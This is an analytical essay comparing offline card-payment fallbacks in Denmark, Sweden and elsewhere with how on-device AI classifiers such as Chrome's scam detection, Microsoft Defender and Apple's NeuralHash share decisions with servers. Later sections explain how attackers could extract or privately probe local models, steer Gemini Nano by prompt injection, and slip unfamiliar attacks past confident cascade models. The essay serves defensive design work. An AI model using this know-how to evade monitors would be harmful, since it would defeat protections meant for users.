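Suppose a shop's connection fails for an afternoon, and 1,000 customers each want to pay £40 by card. If the shop refuses cards, half of the honest customers pay another way and the other half leave. If it accepts cards, one payment in 200 turns out to be bad. That is five times the usual rate, because some people take advantage of the outage.

If the shop accepts cards, it earns £10 on each of the 995 baskets that are paid for and loses £30 of goods on each of the five that are not, for a profit of £9,800. If it refuses them, it earns £4,975. Refusing would be the better choice only if more than one in seven payments were bad.

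The margin is that wide because half of the customers would have left. If 95% could pay in cash or come back later, the shop should start refusing cards once about 1.6% of payments were bad. The case for offline approval is therefore strongest where people have stopped carrying cash. Kjemtrup (2023) reports in *Offline card payments as a payment contingency measure*, an analysis for the Danish central bank, that half of Danes carry less than 100 kroner (about €13) in cash.

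So the same shop can want a floor limit near zero while the line works and a much higher one when it is down. Banks can set this up with the default action codes, but they may not want to, because the shop gets most of the benefit. If the issuer guaranteed all 1,000 payments in the example, the shop would be £5,025 better off than if it had refused cards, and the issuer would lose £200, leaving fees aside.

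### Who bears the loss

The card networks' rules determine who pays, and Kjemtrup notes that they differ between Dankort, Mastercard and Visa. The issuer typically bears all or part of the loss on an offline approval if the shop followed the rules, whether the cause is fraud or a customer without enough money in their account.

If the shop did not follow the rules, for example by accepting a payment that the card and terminal never approved, the loss typically moves to the acquirer. According to Kjemtrup, the acquirer often passes it on to the shop. Nets (2025) warns shop staff in Denmark to minimise losses by keeping to the offline limits in their agreement.

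With deferred authorization, the shop takes the risk from the start. Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, advises shops to weigh that risk against the sales they would lose by refusing cards or by trusting customers to come back and pay. A shop can reduce the risk by setting a maximum amount on its terminals or by not selling certain goods during an outage. The bank doesn't say which goods, but spirits and gift cards seem more attractive to thieves than milk.

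The Danish documents call an offline approval "local authorization". The two methods compare as follows:

| | Offline approval | Deferred authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at the till | Card and terminal approve or refuse | None; the terminal stores the payment |
| What customers can use | Physical cards with an offline function, usually with a PIN | All cards in the networks covered, and phones |
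| Limit on spending | Stored in the chip | Set by the shop on its terminal, if at all |
| Who normally bears the loss | Issuer | Shop |

The chip's counters limit how much a thief can take from one stolen card through offline approvals, but deferred authorization has no such limit. A thief can even use a card that the issuer has already cancelled, because the terminal can't check with the issuer until the connection returns. Deferred authorization lets through more bad payments than offline approval, and the shop bears the loss.

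### Limits on tapping without a PIN

The European Union uses similar counters for a different purpose, to limit contactless payments made without a PIN or another identity check. Its 2018 rules on customer authentication allow up to €50 per tap. The bank must also cap payments since the last full check, at either €150 in total or five in a row. A 2022 amendment did not change these limits.

With a limit of five taps, a thief could spend €250 in €50 purchases before needing a PIN, while a limit on total spending would require one after about €150. An honest customer who buys only €3 coffees would reach the five-tap limit after spending €15, but could buy about 50 cups before reaching the spending limit.

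Britain had a similar rule with higher amounts until the regulator relaxed it in March 2026. In both places, a bank can waive the PIN and still authorize every tap online.

By contrast, most of Europe's new offline schemes can approve a payment without involving the bank, but they require the physical card and the PIN. A thief who finds a card in the street can tap to pay with it but normally can't use it for one of these offline payments.

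### After the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a grid failure in Spain cut the power in Spain and Portugal. Card terminals shut down because they had lost power or their network connection, and cash machines stopped too. Oliver Wyman's *Open For Business*, a report commissioned by Visa, describes how deferred authorization kept Visa cards usable at many merchants. It does not give the number of merchants or the number of stored payments that issuers later refused.

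In October 2026, German trade publications reported that Mastercard would require support for offline approval across Europe. *Bezahlen beim Stromausfall* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) and *Mastercard macht Kartenzahlungen für Stromausfälle fit* (Hesse, 2026) both state that all new Mastercard cards must support it from February 2027, and all newly installed or replaced terminals from May 2027. Both give a ceiling of €200 for chip-and-PIN payments. The issuer sets the actual limit and stores it on the chip.

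The €200 ceiling applies to each payment, so it does not show how much an issuer could lose on a stolen card. If one issuer allows a total of €200 offline between online payments and another allows €1,000, both can comply with the ceiling, but a thief with the PIN could take five times as much from the second. The reported requirement also lets an issuer choose a limit so low that the card is little use in a long outage.

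The rule also doesn't help much in a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal, because both the terminal and the shop need electricity. The largest Danish supermarket chains told Danmarks Nationalbank that a power cut would force them to close or shorten their opening hours. Offline approval is more useful when the power is on but the network, the processor or the bank has failed, as in the Danish outages described below.

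Existing cards and terminals do not switch over automatically, and Mastercard expects the change to take three to five years. During that time, whether a payment works in an outage will depend on which card the customer has and how old the shop's terminal is.

### Denmark

Denmark never gave up offline approval. The Dankort began in 1983 as an alternative to cheques, and banks did not check the customer's balance when it was used. Today its offline limit is far higher than those of the international cards. Danmarks Nationalbank gives this breakdown of cards issued in Denmark:

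| Card | No offline approval | Limit of 1,000–1,500 kroner | Limit of 3,000 kroner or more | Limit of 20,000 kroner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 41% | 59% | – | – |
| Mastercard | 35% | 17% | 49% | – |
| Dankort | – | – | – | 100% |

Kjemtrup estimated that one person needs about 100 kroner a day for food, medicine and fuel, and a family of four about 250. A card with a limit of 1,000 kroner would therefore last one person ten days and the family four. The Dankort's 20,000 kroner would last the family 80 days, much longer than any outage the authorities are planning for. An issuer that wanted to cover only a week or two of essentials could accept much less risk.

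Banks typically set the limits on Visa and Mastercard cards based on the risk of different customer groups. They usually don't tell customers the amounts, partly for competitive reasons and partly to discourage abuse. Kjemtrup points out that a bank cannot refuse a payment or block a card during an outage, so a customer who knew the limit could overspend up to it. But a family that doesn't know its limit can't plan its shopping, and the analysis suggests that banks may need to be more open about the limits.

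#### The July 2025 outage

Denmark had the technology for offline payments, but many shops were not ready to use it. When the systems of Nets, the country's main payment processor, failed in July 2025, several shops kept selling by switching to offline approval. Others did not know they had the option or had not set it up (Payment Expert, 2025). A central bank official told a forum that some staff had not been trained to activate offline approval (Eurofi, *Retail payment innovation*, 2025).

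A terminal may also fail to switch to offline mode automatically. Danmarks Nationalbank explains that this can happen when the terminal is still connected to the card system but online payments are failing. It therefore recommends that staff know how to switch manually, even in shops with automatic switching. Staff may not be able to call head office for instructions, because the same fault could have cut off the telephones.

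This gives the cashier an important role again, but a different one from 1990. Cashiers now have to recognise an outage and switch the terminal to offline mode correctly, but they aren't expected to spot a thief. Someone who can switch a terminal to offline mode can also do it when nothing is wrong, so the shop has to train its staff without making the switch too easy to misuse.

#### Why Denmark chose deferred authorization

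Denmark did not rely on offline approval by the chip for its national contingency scheme, mainly because people increasingly pay by phone. Apple Pay and Google Pay don't work with offline approval in Denmark, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) reports that such wallets account for one in three payments in shops. If the scheme relied on chip approval, customers who had left their card at home or forgotten its PIN would not be able to buy food.

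Deferred authorization lets customers pay as they normally do. Airlines have long used it for sales on board. In the Danish scheme, terminals can store payments for at least seven days. When the Danish Payments Council published *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*, adults with a Danish Dankort, Mastercard or Visa card could use the scheme in most nationwide supermarket chains. The council expected 40% of pharmacies to join in June 2026 and the rest in the third quarter. *Denmark Readies Emergency Reserve Bank to Fight Cyberattacks* (O'Dwyer, 2026) gave the end of the year as the date for full operation.

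Shops outside the scheme can still use ordinary offline approval, and 80% of Danes have at least one card that works with it in most of these shops. Danmarks Nationalbank reports that Visa's rules used to forbid such approvals, but that in early 2025 Visa began to allow them in shops selling groceries, medicine and transport needs such as fuel. The zero limit therefore no longer applies to every Visa payment in Europe, though it still applies in most kinds of shop.

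Nets had another failure in May 2026. The central bank's governor, Ulrik Nødgaard, said the scheme kept many grocery customers from noticing. Mastercard told IT Finanzmagazin that numerous payments went through in Denmark during an outage that spring. This is encouraging compared with the previous July, but both accounts come from organisations that promote offline payments, and neither gives the number of payments or the losses. Customers who did notice could still use cash or instant transfers between bank accounts, which rose sharply.

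The central bank now advises households to keep at least two physical cards from different networks, with their PINs, and about 250 kroner in cash per person. Two cards also provide two offline allowances, which help a family in a long outage but equally help a thief who has the wallet and has watched the owner type in both PINs.

Even with these preparations, Danmarks Nationalbank wants offline payments to remain a fallback. Its *Payment recommendations for merchants in physical commerce* advises busy shops to consider a second acquirer or a spare terminal system, because accepting payments online reduces the risk of misuse.

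### Sweden, Latvia and Estonia

Sweden chose to have the chip approve offline payments, with the issuer bearing the risk. The Riksbank, the central bank, began talks with banks, card networks, acquirers and retailers in autumn 2024. Its *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out the agreement, which is meant to let people buy food, medicine and fuel during disruptions of up to seven days.

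The agreement contains two limits. When data connections fail, the card networks should let shops that sell essential goods accept at least 2,000 kronor (about €200) per payment, at the issuer's risk. New cards should also have a total offline allowance that covers at least one week of a household's essential purchases. Each issuer settles the exact amount with the Riksbank.

If a Swedish family spends about as much on essentials as a Danish one, a week's purchases come to roughly €235. An issuer that chose the minimum total limit would then approve one payment of €200, the most allowed at once, and very little afterwards. This would restrict a thief much more tightly than the Dankort's design does.

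Under the agreement, terminals must always try to go online before they approve a payment offline. Retailers should also make sure that nobody abuses the offline function. The second requirement matters because a guarantee from the issuer gives a dishonest shop a reason to unplug its own network cable. The shop could then accept stolen cards, send in the payments a few days later and claim the money. A dispute over whether the line was really down would be hard to settle from the card's data alone.

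Issuers can update older cards by sending a script to the chip or by replacing them. A script normally reaches a card only when it is inserted, so customers who always tap may not find out until an outage that their card still has an old, low limit.

The scheme also leaves out customers whose bank will not let them overdraw, mostly people under 18. An issuer that approves a payment without checking the balance is in effect offering a small loan. It can reasonably refuse to lend to a 15-year-old, even though some 15-year-olds may do their family's shopping.

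The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) announced that the scheme had started on 1 July 2026, with seven issuers, both international networks and four acquirers. The scheme works only with a physical card and a PIN, and for fuel only at staffed petrol stations. Under the agreement, each party should "strive" to take certain measures, so its success depends largely on cooperation. The Riksbank is also looking into an offline version of Swish, Sweden's mobile payment service. When the card scheme started, Sweden had not reported a large outage that would test it.

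Mastercard has also introduced offline approval in Latvia and Estonia. In Latvia, some shops kept taking cards during a storm if they had a generator to power the terminal. This supports the idea that the chip can replace a lost connection, but it also shows that offline approval still depends on electricity. Thiffault (2026) reported in November, in *Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says*, that the Baltic authorities were strengthening their payment systems against both power and telecoms failures.

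### How common are these fallbacks?

Denmark and Sweden are unusual. Tronco reports on a survey of 25 central banks, published on 1 December 2026, in which 23 (92%) described offline payments in their country as unavailable or available only in limited or proprietary forms. More than 70% thought a 24-hour outage at their largest payment provider would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability.

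OMFIF's Digital Monetary Institute, part of a think tank for central banks, published the survey with Giesecke+Devrient, a German maker of banknotes and payment cards that would benefit if more countries bought offline payment technology. The 92% figure also combines countries with no scheme and countries with a partial one, and a system like Denmark's, which covers groceries and pharmacies, could arguably count as "limited". The survey is better evidence that central banks are worried than of how many shops would have to close their tills.

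In the same survey, 71% named offline payments as one of the areas most in need of public intervention. The shop in the earlier example suggests why. Offline approval may be worth thousands of pounds to a shop and its customers during an outage, but for the issuer it is mainly an additional risk, so a bank acting alone has little reason to offer a generous limit. Both Nordic central banks dealt with this by bringing the parties together, although in Sweden the issuers agreed to carry the risk and in Denmark's scheme it stayed with the shops.

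### The missing figures on offline losses

The new limits would be much easier to judge if banks published their losses on payments that no issuer had approved beforehand. The usual fraud statistics don't show these losses separately. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank classify card fraud by whether the payment was remote, whether the customer passed a strong identity check and, if not, which exemption applied. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, sorts losses by type of fraud, such as stolen cards or remote purchases. The Banque de France mainly separates payments in shops, contactless payments, cash withdrawals and online purchases.

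All of these figures count a €150 purchase approved by the chip alone together with one that the issuer approved online. A low overall fraud rate is therefore weak evidence about fraud under a €200 offline limit, particularly if it comes from years when issuers approved nearly every payment online. Issuers could calculate the fraud rate for offline approvals alone, since they know which payments they paid without authorizing them.

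The most useful figure for deferred authorization would be the share of stored payments that issuers later refuse. Shops and acquirers already have this information from the outage of May 2026. The shop in the example above could tolerate refusal of up to one in seven stored payments, so even a rough figure would show whether Danish shops are near the point where they should refuse cards.

A low share in May would still be weak evidence about a longer outage, because people who did not notice the failure could not exploit it and thieves would have had little time to prepare. After several days of news reports, thieves would know that the banks could not block a card, and they could use the same stolen card in one supermarket after another until the connection returned.

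## How do on-device AI classifiers share decisions with a server today?

Chrome's phishing check can clear a web page on the user's device, but it needs a response from Google's servers before it can warn about one. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, allows or blocks a file locally if its models classify it with high confidence, and checks the rest with Microsoft's servers. Chrome on Android uses a model on the phone to warn about notifications, without needing confirmation from a server. The division of work can also change quickly. In October 2026, Google moved the language model that helps Chrome detect scams from users' devices to its own servers.

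### How Chrome checks a page

Chrome checks the sites a user visits against lists of dangerous sites kept by Google's Safe Browsing service. Like a hot card file, these lists cover only what somebody has already found. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) reports that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so many may disappear before Google has examined them.

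Chrome therefore also has a small classifier that examines the page itself. Its code is public in Chromium (2020), the open-source project behind Chrome, and developers have kept updating it. Chrome skips some pages, such as those in private tabs and nearly all of those on a list of highly trusted sites. When any other page loads, the classifier scores how closely it resembles a phishing page, which imitates a real site to steal passwords or card details.

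If the score is low, Chrome normally ends the check without sending a report. If it is high, Chrome sends a report to Safe Browsing and shows a full-page warning only if Safe Browsing confirms the result. The local classifier is thus a prefilter, meaning that it sorts cases and leaves the doubtful ones for a later decision.

If the report gets no usable reply, Chrome shows no warning. A terminal with lenient default codes behaves similarly when the line is down. Chrome also stores Safe Browsing's answers for 30 minutes if the page was dangerous and for a day if it was harmless. During that time, it does not repeat the page-load check on that address.

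According to Chromium, the basic report contains the page's address without its parameters, and features such as the number of resources the page loads and whether it contains words typical of phishing. For people who have chosen Enhanced Protection, the report can also include the chain of pages that led to the suspicious one and, if they are signed in, a token for their account. Over a billion users had turned on this mode by 2025, according to *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026).

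Under Enhanced Protection, Google also receives the address of each site the user visits and a small sample of its content, according to Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome*. Under Standard Protection, the default, Google receives full addresses and bits of page content only when a site does something suspicious.

### When Chrome reports a page that looks clean

If the user has Enhanced Protection, a scam page that gets a low score from the local classifier can still be reported to the server. Some behaviours trigger a report regardless of the score, including asking to lock the keyboard, making the phone vibrate and asking for permission to send notifications. Tech support scams often take over the screen and keyboard to frighten people into calling a fake helpline, so a page's behaviour can be better evidence of a scam than its appearance.

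When Safe Browsing checks an address in real time, its reply can also instruct Chrome to report the page, even if the local classifier finds nothing wrong. Similarly, a card issuer can instruct a card to go online at its next payment.

Chrome also reports a few other pages chosen at random. The probability in the code is one in a million, although the programmers' comment beside it gives one in 100,000. If 5,000 people with Enhanced Protection open a scam page that the classifier misses, the chance that random selection reports it at least once is about 0.5% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one. By comparison, the terminal in the earlier invented payment example sent 10% of small payments to the bank.

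Such a low rate is little use for catching a particular scam, but it can help Google measure how well its classifier works. If a billion users each loaded 20 eligible pages a day, Google would receive about 20,000 random reports daily. That should be enough to estimate how often the classifier misses a scam, provided Google can recognise the scams among the reports.

Chrome also rechecks a random sample of visits to sites on its highly trusted list, but only with the local classifier. In an earlier version of the Chromium code, it rechecked one such visit in 20. It now rechecks one in 10,000, so it would be much less likely to detect a scam page that a criminal had put on a trusted site.

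Chrome's count limits contact with the server, whereas the count in a payment card forces contact with the bank. By default, Chrome sends at most three reports in 24 hours, and after the third it stops running the check until the oldest report is a day old. Google can set a different limit for people with Enhanced Protection. The cap reduces the load on the servers, but somebody who opens three suspicious pages in one morning could lose this protection for the rest of the day, although Chrome would still check pages against Safe Browsing's lists.

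Google can switch many of these features on or off remotely, so a feature in Chrome's code may not be active for a particular user.

### From the device to the server

In May 2025, Google added Gemini Nano, a small version of its Gemini language model, to this process. The model ran on the user's computer. When a page did something typical of a tech support scam, Chrome used the model to extract signals from the page's content, such as the page's intent. Chrome then sent these signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site and made the final decision.

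Gemini Nano therefore provided evidence but could not clear or block a page. If the computer could not run Gemini Nano, the code had Chrome send the report anyway, with a note that the model was unavailable.

Bawa and colleagues gave two reasons for running the model on the device. It could examine a page when the user saw it, before Google had visited the site. It could also examine the same version of the page that the user saw, whereas some scam sites show a harmless version to Google's crawlers.

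On 20 October 2026, Google announced that it had moved this scam detection to its servers for Enhanced Protection users. The server version can keep both advantages, because the browser can still collect the text that the user sees and send it. The main drawback is reduced privacy. Under the 2025 design, the model's summary left the device, and now the text of the page can leave it too, as Rijo reports.

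The server model may also have limits. A settings file in Chromium (2017) includes an option for Android phones to detect scams with a server model instead of the on-device one, up to a maximum number of scans per day.

At the same time, Google also added a milder Chrome warning for "suspicious" sites, for which Safe Browsing has less evidence, and kept the full-page red warning for "dangerous" ones. The milder warning lets Google flag more pages, because a mistake does less harm to an honest site. Rijo notes that Google has not published the threshold between the two levels or said how the owner of a wrongly flagged site can appeal.

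Chrome also began to check text that users copy from web pages. The check targets ClickFix, a trick in which a page persuades people to copy a harmful command and run it on their computer. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, notes that the copied text may go to Google. In the published code, Chrome first looks on the device for a command that downloads something, an address to download from and a command that runs the result. It includes the full text in its report only if it finds all three and Google has enabled that option.

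It is hard to tell how much the local models have helped. In 2025, Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* stated that Enhanced Protection keeps users twice as safe from phishing and other scams as Standard Protection. *Google says Chrome’s Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer* (Li, 2026) put the company's figure at ten times by October 2026. Both figures cover the whole mode, including checks on Google's servers, so neither shows how much the classifier or Gemini Nano contributed.

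### Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender's local models classify a file within milliseconds and can block it without contacting the cloud. When their result is unclear, Defender sends a description of the file to Microsoft's cloud service, which often replies within milliseconds too. If the description isn't enough to classify the file, the service can request the file itself.

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how one file went through these steps. At 11:17 one morning in October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded new ransomware, a program that locks people's files and demands payment, disguised as an update to Adobe's Flash player. Defender flagged the file as suspicious and queried the cloud service. Several models there also flagged it, but not with enough confidence to block it, so the service instructed Defender to lock the file, upload it and wait. The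 service processed the file within a few seconds.

Locking the file matters because a program can do its damage as soon as it runs. Microsoft also allows the file to open while the cloud analysis continues. This avoids the delay, but a harmful file will already have started to run when the result arrives. A shop that uses deferred authorization takes a similar risk.

The description includes fingerprints of the file, its size, who signed it, what it has done on the computer and where it came from. Microsoft says that the description contains no personal data and that it scrambles details such as file names, but its examples include the download address and the computer's geographical location.

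Uploading the whole file is more intrusive, so by default Defender uploads programs automatically but asks the user first if a file is likely to contain personal information. The default also leaves out macros, which are small programs inside Word documents. Microsoft recommends uploading everything, because many attacks begin with phishing. The default protects privacy but withholds some of the files attackers are likely to send.

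An organisation can also turn off file uploads. The cloud service must then classify files from their descriptions alone. If the organisation turns off cloud protection altogether, Defender has only its local models and similar functions.

Microsoft says Defender contacts the cloud when there is doubt about a file, and does not list random selection or a count among the triggers. If a local model classifies a harmful file as safe with high confidence, the cloud service may therefore not examine it at that stage. Once the program runs, according to Microsoft, the local software watches for suspicious sequences of behaviour, which can trigger another analysis in the cloud.

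The company reports that Defender blocks five billion threats on devices every month. It doesn't separate threats blocked by local decisions from those blocked by cloud decisions, so the figure doesn't show how much the cloud checks add.

### Warnings that stay on the phone

Some websites get permission to send notifications to a phone and use it to send fake virus alerts or prize offers. Neowin's *Google Chrome now uses Gemini Nano to fight online scams* describes a Chrome for Android feature in which a model on the phone warns the user about misleading notifications. The user then decides what to do. Google has also put on-device scam warnings in its Messages and Phone apps.

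The phone does not need a server to confirm a warning like this, and a mistake does fairly little harm because the user can still read the notification. A wrongly blocked website or deleted file would be harder to fix.

Chromium's settings also let Chrome withdraw a site's permission to send notifications after the on-device model flags a certain number of them as suspicious within a set number of days. To reduce mistakes, Chrome leaves the permission in place if the user engages with the site a lot. The count of suspicious notifications resembles the card's count of offline payments, but reaching the limit leads to another local decision instead of contact with a server.

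Chrome can report the contents of a notification to Google if the user consents. Those reports could help Google find the model's mistakes, but they will not be a random sample because they come only from users who consent.

The three systems compare as follows:

| | Chrome's page check | Microsoft Defender | Android notification warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device may decide alone | That a page looks harmless | To allow or block a file, if its models are sure | To warn the user or withdraw a site's permission |
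| What triggers escalation | A high score, certain page behaviour or a request from the server | An unclear file or suspicious behaviour | None needed for a warning |
| Data sent | Page address and features; more under Enhanced Protection | A description of the file, then possibly the file | Notification contents, with consent |
| Random selection | One page load in a million, under Enhanced Protection | None described | None described for warnings |
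| Use of a count | Limits the number of reports | None described | Can end a site's permission |

### Apple's photo matching

Apple once designed a photo-checking system in which a count determined when its servers could read any of the results. In August 2021, it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, with known images of child sexual abuse. A model called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code, designed to stay the same if the photo was resized or slightly altered. The phone would attach an encrypted result to each upload, and neither the phone nor Apple would be able to read a single photo's result on its own.

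Apple's servers could open the matching results only after an account reached a threshold, which Apple initially set at 30 matches. A second matching program, which ran only on the servers, would then check those images. If they matched again, a person would review them before Apple reported the account.

The threshold protected well against accidental matches. If one innocent photo in a million matched by chance, somebody with 20,000 photos would have about a 2% chance of a single false match and practically no chance of 30. The threshold was much less effective against a deliberate attack, because a person who could make one harmless image match could make 30 and send them all to a victim. Apple relied on the second program and the reviewer to guard against such attacks.

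Less than two weeks after the announcement, a developer published a working copy of NeuralHash, rebuilt from files already in Apple's software. Others soon used it to produce a meaningless grey image with the same code as a photo of a dog. Apple replied that the copy was not the final version and that the server would run a separate check.

The copy let people test images privately as often as they liked. It did not give them the second program or the list of abuse-image codes in readable form. They could show that two images matched on the device, but not that a false match would get past the server.

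Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022 without deploying the complete design. Critics mainly objected that governments could force the company to search for other material, so Apple's decision is not evidence that copying the model would have defeated the system.

### What an attacker gains from a copy

Model extraction was already common among phone apps at that time. Sun, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the device. Of these, 41% did not protect their models. The researchers still extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they tried. Protection may have improved since, so these rates are only a rough guide to today's apps.

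Chrome's on-device model, Gemini Nano, has been easy to find. *Chrome's AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* reports that its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are in a 4 GB file in the browser's data folder. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, from the security company TrendAI, adds that any website with a secure connection can run the installed model without a consent prompt or a limit on the number of requests. Someone who wants to see how the model responds to a text may therefore not need to extract the weights.

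Access to Gemini Nano still does not provide a copy of Chrome's scam detection. Gemini Nano is a general model that Chrome also uses for tasks such as writing help. Its response to a scam page depends on the instructions it receives, and Safe Browsing combined its answers with information that was never on the device.

The main advantage of testing on a copy of the classifier is that no one else sees the failed attempts. If a scammer has written 100 versions of a page and the local classifier would miss five, the scammer can find those five by testing all 100 on the copy. If the scammer tried them on the public instead, each of the other 95 could produce a report, and Google could learn what those pages had in common.

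How useful those five pages are to a scammer depends on what happens after a clean local result. In Chrome's page-load check, Chrome usually checks no further after a clean result, so a copy of that small classifier would be useful to the scammer. But if the user has Enhanced Protection, a page that asks to lock the keyboard goes to the server whatever the local result, and the scammer still has to get past Safe Browsing.

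An attacker might also try to manipulate the model's answer. Bawa and colleagues named two possible attacks that Google was studying in 2025: prompt injection, in which a page contains text meant to steer the model, and attacks that exploit the timing of the check. Having a private copy of the model would make it easier for an attacker to practice either one.

Moving Gemini to the server makes this kind of private testing harder. Scammers can still open their own pages in Chrome and see whether a warning appears, but each test now sends the page to Google. In the published code, the small classifier that runs when a page loads is still on the device, as are the default limit on reports and the rate of random selection. Anyone can read these defaults online, whereas card fraudsters once had to bribe shop staff to learn a floor limit.

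## Which lessons from card payments carry over to on-device classifiers?

Random checks and central lists carry over to on-device classifiers with few changes. A floor limit carries over if the designer bases it on something an attacker can't easily disguise, such as a link in a message, rather than on the model's own confidence. Counters are weaker than in payments because a scammer can get a new phone number more easily than a thief can get another card. The one-way rule also works, but it causes more false alarms. Only the floor limit offers much protection against a single attack that does severe harm.

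Much of the AI evidence comes from research on model cascades. *Gatekeeper* (2025) describes cascades as systems in which a small model that needs little compute handles the requests it can and passes the rest to a larger one.

### Rules that still work when attackers know them

Card fraudsters often knew the floor limit, yet British fraud on reported cards fell sharply in the years when banks lowered it. Random selection depends even less on secrecy, because a thief who knows that a terminal sends 10% of £20 payments to the bank still can't tell which ones it will send.

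Designers of on-device classifiers need rules like these because they can't count on keeping the model secret. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers took a content classifier that Google ships on Android phones and rebuilt it in a form that standard attack methods can use. A defence that depends on hidden weights fails after that, but a 1% random check works as well as before.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model people who may lie to get a payment, and an authority that announces in advance how often it will check each kind of claim. A liar's expected gain is the payment minus the penalty times the chance of an audit, so the authority can deter lies even when everybody knows the audit rates.

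Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, apply the same reasoning to people who try to fool a classifier. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

p × L ≥ G

where p is the chance of detection, L is what the cheat loses if caught, including the benefit they were hoping for, and G is the advantage of cheating over the honest alternative when nobody checks. In their example, an applicant can fake an asset report at a cost of 0.2 or earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6, and being caught costs 2. G is then 0.4, so a detection rate of 20% is enough. At 5% the applicant fakes the report, and at 40% the applicant earns the credential.

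The formula also shows that random checks need a penalty in place of secrecy. A scammer whose message fails a check may lose only that message. If sending another costs almost nothing, the checks would have to catch nearly every message to deter anyone. Checking 1% of messages deters a scammer only if being caught costs about 100 times what one message earns. Card payments can come closer to a penalty of that size, because one contact with the issuer may end the use of a stolen card, and the thief then loses all the payments he still hoped to make.

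Harsher penalties look attractive for this reason, and they can only help in Das and colleagues' model, where no honest person is ever punished. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for false accusations and find that a firm which doesn't bear the harm they cause will prefer harsher penalties and fewer checks than would be best for society. A messaging company that suspends accounts has much the same incentive.

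A low rate of checking may still be worth having even if it deters nobody immediately. In the model of repeated inspections in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a small guaranteed audit rate is useful even though it is too low to prevent a violation in any one period.

### What should the limit measure?

A floor limit works because the terminal has the correct amount. A thief can't make a £500 television look like a £20 purchase, and the loss from an offline payment can't exceed its amount, whatever else goes wrong.

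For a classifier, the obvious counterpart to a floor limit is a confidence threshold, above which the device settles a case itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds. A detector that needs little computing settles the cases with very high or very low scores, and a language model that needs more handles the rest. This saves a lot of computing, but confidence is a poor substitute for a transaction amount because it comes from the same model whose judgement is in doubt. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that a simple confidence threshold for passing cases from a device to the cloud carries no formal guarantee of reliability.

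The closest test of the idea comes from web security. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied systems in which a fast model closes most web requests and sends the rest to a slower, more careful examiner. They excluded each of seven attack families in turn from everything used to train or adjust the fast model. They then placed the excluded attacks inside real browsing requests and let the model escalate 5% of harmless traffic.

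ModernBERT, a small language model, was one of the fast models. The hardest attack family for it was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files that a website is not meant to share. ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of these attacks when it had trained on others like them, but only 50% to 81%, depending on the training run, when it had trained only on the other six families. It also gave 37% to 60% of these unfamiliar attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks. The model was therefore often highly confident in cases that needed a second look, much as a terminal would fail to send a £500 payment for online approval if it read the amount as £5.

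The loss grows when the examiner has less capacity. The ModernBERT run that did best with a budget of 5% of harmless traffic escalated only 6% of the new traversal attacks when the budget was 0.1%.

Two fast commercial models, Jev and Clef, avoided this failure and escalated at least 97.6% of every attack family within the 5% budget. Kisielewicz and colleagues did not train them on the attacks, but their makers may have, since the attacks are well known. The researchers also used both models through online services, so the result is little evidence of what a phone could run.

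A classifier's confidence can mislead even when nobody is attacking it. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tested an image-recognition cascade in which the small model kept any picture where its confidence was at least 70% and passed on the rest. As the researchers gradually degraded the pictures, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The small model should have passed on more of them, but the share it passed on dropped from about 50% to between 34% and 39%.

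Related work on selective classification, where a model declines to answer if it is unsure, supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that for models of satellite images, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of cases fell to zero as image quality dropped, and some models did worse than if no cases had been set aside. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains that most work in this field assumes new cases will resemble the training data. Scammers have a strong incentive to make their cases different. According to *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), attackers can also target the decision about which model should handle a case, though the paper proposes a defence with mathematical guarantees.

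A better limit would use facts that the device can observe directly. Chrome already does this when it reports a page for asking to lock the keyboard, even if the local model classifies the page as harmless. A messaging app could likewise report any text with a link from an unknown sender. Scammers could leave the link out, but they would then have to run the scam without it, much as a thief who stays below the floor limit has to settle for cheaper goods.

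Such rules also escalate harmless cases. Kisielewicz and colleagues took 62 requests that exploited recent software flaws and replaced the harmful part of each with an ordinary value, such as a search term. Jev escalated 37% of these harmless copies, compared with about 5% of normal harmless traffic. Real delivery companies send links from unfamiliar numbers too. A limit based on links is practical only if the check uses few resources and the customer hardly notices it.

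### What a 1% check can catch

Suppose a server checks 1% of the cases that a device would otherwise clear, chosen at random, and always recognises an attack when it sees one. The chance that it catches at least one of n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

On average, an attacker would get 99 attempts through before the server checks one. If each does £20 of harm, the total is about £2,000, which a large company might accept, but if each empties a victim's savings of £50,000, the total is almost £5 million. To catch a single attempt with a probability of 63%, the server would have to check 63% of all cases, by which point the local model hardly saves any work. Random checks therefore suit spam and small, repeated frauds but are close to useless against a single carefully prepared attack.

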